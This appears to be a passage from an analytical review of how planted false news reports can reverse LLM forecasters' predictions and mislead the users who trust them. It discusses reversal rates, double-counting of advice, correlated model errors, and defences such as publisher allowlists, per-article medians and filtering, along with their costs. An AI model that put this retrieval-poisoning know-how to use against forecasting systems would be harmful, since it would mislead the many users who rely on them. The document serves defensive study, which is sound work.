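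If those weights also apply to probabilities, a false report can move a user's forecast from below 50% to above it, even when the user only partly trusts the adviser. For example, a user puts the chance of a dock strike at 20%, and a personal AI with a false report of a strike date in its input forecasts 95%. A weight of 0.55 on the advice would move the user to 61%. A second way of measuring the weight gave 0.41 for the personal AI, which would move the user to 51%.

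*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the model had after that.

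When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants did not detect the bad adviser from its arguments alone. The accurate model persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

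An adviser that has read a planted report is more like one with a good record that suddenly gives a wrong answer. The first experiment included 24 participants whose model had argued for the right answer four times and then argued for a false one. Their confidence moved an average of 46 points towards the false answer, almost the same as the average for everyone whose adviser had a perfect record (45 points). The group is small, and these participants were probably easy to persuade because the last question was the one each had been least sure of.

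Participants had reason to follow the model. A separate group of students had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing, so almost any informed adviser would have been worth listening to. The consent form warned participants that the study involved some deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

### A deliberately biased assistant

The best evidence that people can cope with bad advice comes from an older experiment on real forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) had 991 people answer six questions about quantities such as the number of commercial flights in operation on 31 December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo told to forecast like a superforecaster, and a second could consult the same model told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker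 model that was told not to forecast.

The biased assistant's own forecasts were far too high. When the researchers asked it directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, its answer was 471% above the true figure, compared with 20% for the good assistant. But average errors were 28% smaller than the control group's among people who used the biased assistant, and 24% smaller among those who used the good one. Without one question about Bitcoin, the reductions were 29% with the biased assistant and 41% with the good one.

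People evidently did not just copy the biased assistant's numbers. Its users had about the same average error on the migration question as the control group, which would hardly have been possible if most of them had accepted a figure nearly six times too high. They may have used the assistant for background and ignored its more extreme estimates. But the control group had a weaker model and received no forecasts, so the experiment can't separate the value of the biased advice from the value of a better assistant.

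This is reassuring about careless advisers but less so about planted reports. An absurd number warns the user that something is wrong, but a forecast of 61% for a dock strike looks ordinary. The biased assistant also had no internet access and no recent news, so it couldn't support its errors with a specific event. An adviser that has read a false report can give a date, a quotation and a plausible explanation.

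In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people moved less towards a language model's guess when the guess was wrong. They were also more accurate in these cases if they had seen arguments for both answers. This could protect users when a wrong answer rests on poor reasoning, but reading the argument more carefully may not help when the reasoning is sound and the report behind it is false.

People can also trust an adviser without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people found language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but their donations to charity were much the same whether a model, a person or no one advised them. This is a fair but limited objection to the fourth premise, because the models tended to adapt to the user's own view and so gave people little reason to change their minds. Donations also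 depend largely on what a person values, whereas someone asking about a strike wants to know a fact.

### Counting the adviser's view twice

To combine advice with their own information correctly, users need to know how strong the advice is as evidence and how much of it they already knew. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that people have trouble judging how strong the advice is. When an AI whose workings they couldn't see gave them only a recommendation, they may not have treated it as a signal with a known likelihood ratio.

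Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse the second part mathematically. In their model, a user and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity, and each has seen some of the available cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the user has already seen. The user knows how accurate the AI is but wrongly treats its estimate as independent of what they know. The user's expected squared error is then

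1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Each τ is a precision (one divided by a variance), so a higher τ means better information. The starting knowledge has precision τ₀, the user's own cues have τ_H and the AI's have τ_A. The first term is the error the user would have if the AI's cues were all new. The second is the penalty for the overlap.

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, and the user has already seen 70% of what the AI has seen. Without the AI, the user's expected error is 0.50. If the user ignores the overlap, advice from a weak AI of precision 0.5 raises the error to 0.512, while advice from an AI of precision 1 lowers it to 0.489. Allowing for the overlap would reduce these errors to 0.486 and 0.459, respectively.

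Advice always helps this user if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in the example. A precise enough AI does better alone than with this user involved, because the user counts the shared cues twice.

The model is theoretical and includes only genuine cues, but forged cues would make double counting worse. If the user and the adviser have both read the planted story about the failed talks, treating their agreement as confirmation raises the forecast from 43% to 69%, when it should have stayed near 20%. Asking what the adviser has read would be more useful here than asking how confident it is. Possible forgery is also a reason not to remove the user too quickly, even when the AI is usually the better forecaster, because the user may know something that exposes the story.

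### Whether anyone notices in time

Users could catch a false report by checking it, but AI search may make them less likely to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people researching consumer products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong. In another experiment, people who answered medical questions with AI checked facts less and did worse. The review also describes cases in which people rejected correct advice.

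Feedback helped in Jones and colleagues' experiment, but forecasters get it late and in a form that is hard to learn from. Suppose planted reports raise an adviser's forecasts to 70% for events that happen half the time. A user would need about 25 such forecasts to settle for the 20-point gap to be twice the standard error. If forgers target one question in a hundred, that takes about 2,500 forecasts, and the user would also have to know which 25 to examine.

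Public denials are faster. Avon denied the takeover offer almost at once, and a dockworkers' union could deny a false strike date within hours. Someone using a forecast to plan next month's shipping would probably hear the denial in time, but a trader who bought within minutes would not. A forecast made before the denial would also not reflect it unless the system updated the forecast.

Correcting false information can also make people trust accurate information less. Kogan and colleagues found that after the SEC revealed the fraudulent articles, private investors traded less on all news from the same platforms, including legitimate news. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%. Some extra caution was justified, since the existence of forgeries makes every report weaker evidence, but it also hurt honest writers.

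An AI system can also flag a problem without acting on it. The reconstructed AIA system in *One Fabrication Is Enough* includes a supervisor, a model that reviews the forecasts of ten agents. When the researchers gave the system the false report, the supervisor flagged in 29% of runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. It could replace the agents' average forecast only if its confidence was high, and it made that replacement in 10 of 300 runs. A rule that discounts events reported by only one outlet might make better use of these warnings, but the researchers didn't test one.

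### Defences and their costs

The system's operator can try to block false reports before they affect the forecast, most simply by letting the system read only approved publishers. Lu and Zhang restricted their small forecaster to the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their collection, out of about 10,600. False reports under obscure names then had no measurable effect, and accuracy without an attack hardly changed (a Brier score of 0.248 instead of 0.250).

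This works only if the system can confirm who published an article, and if approved publishers don't carry false stories. The Avon offer would have passed, because it was in an official database. Forecasts on local questions may also get worse without a visible change in the average score. A forecaster that reads only the largest publishers could miss the one newspaper that covers the port.

A second defence is to make a separate forecast from each article and take the median, so that one false report can't affect all the forecasts. In Lu and Zhang's test, this cut the average effect of a single report from 0.13 to 0.03. It also improved the normal Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because their small models tended to raise their forecasts when they were given more articles. Five false reports still raised forecasts by 0.13, compared with 0.22 without the defence.

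However, a median, like an average, gives no extra weight to agreement between independent reports. A model given only one article also can't detect the best clue to a forgery, which was that no other outlet had the story.

The third defence is filtering, in which a model or statistical test removes suspicious articles. *One Fabrication Is Enough* tested filtering and a version of separate forecasting that splits the archive into eight parts and makes one forecast from each. The table shows the results on stock questions, with reversal rates in the first two columns of numbers.

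| Defence | Reversed without it (%) | Reversed with it (%) | Decisions changed when there was no attack (%) | Decisions changed by a plain rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 74 | 23 | 27 | 18 |
| Separate forecasts | 82 | 14 | 21 | 9 |
| Both | 20 | 11 | 29 | 9 |

The bottom row starts lower because the system did its own searching in that test and often did not find the false report. The remaining 11% is close to the 9% that reversed by chance.

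Both defences made the system less responsive to real news. The filter removed nearly every invented article, but also 34% of genuine passages and 47% of the new genuine articles added for comparison. The other defence, making separate forecasts, reduced the response to a new genuine article by about a third. With the two defences combined, the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it checked, and each forecast took 48 model calls instead of one.

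Although 29% of decisions changed, some would have changed anyway, so the combination's own effect is about 20 percentage points. Most of that effect is extra caution, since the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. The researchers found no measurable loss of accuracy, but a loss would have been hard to detect because the models were already close to chance on these questions.

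Whether the combined defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If attackers target one question in a hundred with a false report, the defence changes about 20 additional decisions per hundred questions and can prevent at most one reversal. That might suit a fund with a lot of money at stake on each decision, but it would not be worthwhile for most users.

The combination is also unavailable where it is most needed, in forecasters that search the open web, because an operator can divide only an archive it controls. The filter is the only defence in the study that these forecasters can use, and neither study found a defence that would reliably stop a determined attacker. Public descriptions of the AIA and Grok systems mention no such defence, though their developers may use one they haven't described.

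### Asking several models

Putting the same question to several AI advisers helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

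Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A user who consults the three best models may therefore get less varied advice than one who consults three mediocre ones, though it would be a mistake to choose worse models just for variety.

These were exam questions, and planted reports add another problem, because the advisers may all read the same story. On the prediction-market questions in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, each of the four models reversed about 75% of the forecasts that the report opposed. Suppose three such models all find the report and respond independently. The probability that at least two of them follow it is

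0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84%

A majority vote would therefore be less accurate than asking one model. Voting improves accuracy when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but here each model is more likely than not to be misled.

Looking for disagreement among the models would work better. If the three models responded independently, all of them would follow the report only 42% of the time, and at least one would not in the other 58%. If their responses were perfectly correlated, all three would follow it 75% of the time and they would never disagree. Real models probably lie somewhere in between. Models also disagree for ordinary reasons, so a split is a reason to check the evidence but doesn't prove a forgery.

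Giving AI advisers different information may be more useful than choosing different models. The user could ask for one forecast made without search and compare it with one based on news. A large gap would show that the answer depends on something the search found, and the user could then ask which article it was. The forecast made without search will often be out of date, so it is useful only for comparison.

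### The same report given to people

This evidence doesn't show that people would be better off with human advisers. The Avon hoax moved the company's share price by 20% seven years before ChatGPT existed, and fraudulent articles misled private investors without help from a language model. People also count shared evidence twice and give vivid reports too much weight.

The experiments suggest that users trust AI advisers about as much as human ones, or more. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants who received feedback followed advice from language models 83% of the time and advice from other participants 65% of the time. A good record also increased the influence of the models more than that of the human advisers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* found that people gave similar weight to advice from AI and from human experts. The human advisers in Jones and colleagues'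 study had no special expertise, which could explain why they were less persuasive.

Searches found no study that gave the same planted reports to human and AI advisers to see which are easier to manipulate. A fair test would give professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions and archives, with and without the false report, and let both search for as long as they normally would. It should also include genuine reports of equally important events, because an adviser that ignored all surprising news would resist every forgery and still forecast badly. The human forecasters might have an advantage if they could phone the union or the port to check the story, as a journalist would.

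Even if people and models were equally easy to fool, an AI adviser could spread the same error much further, because a forger who misleads a popular AI system may affect everyone who asks it about the port, not just one shipping consultant's clients. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a related effect and found no consistent evidence that a shared assistant made a crowd's combined forecast worse, but their assistants had not been given a shared false report.
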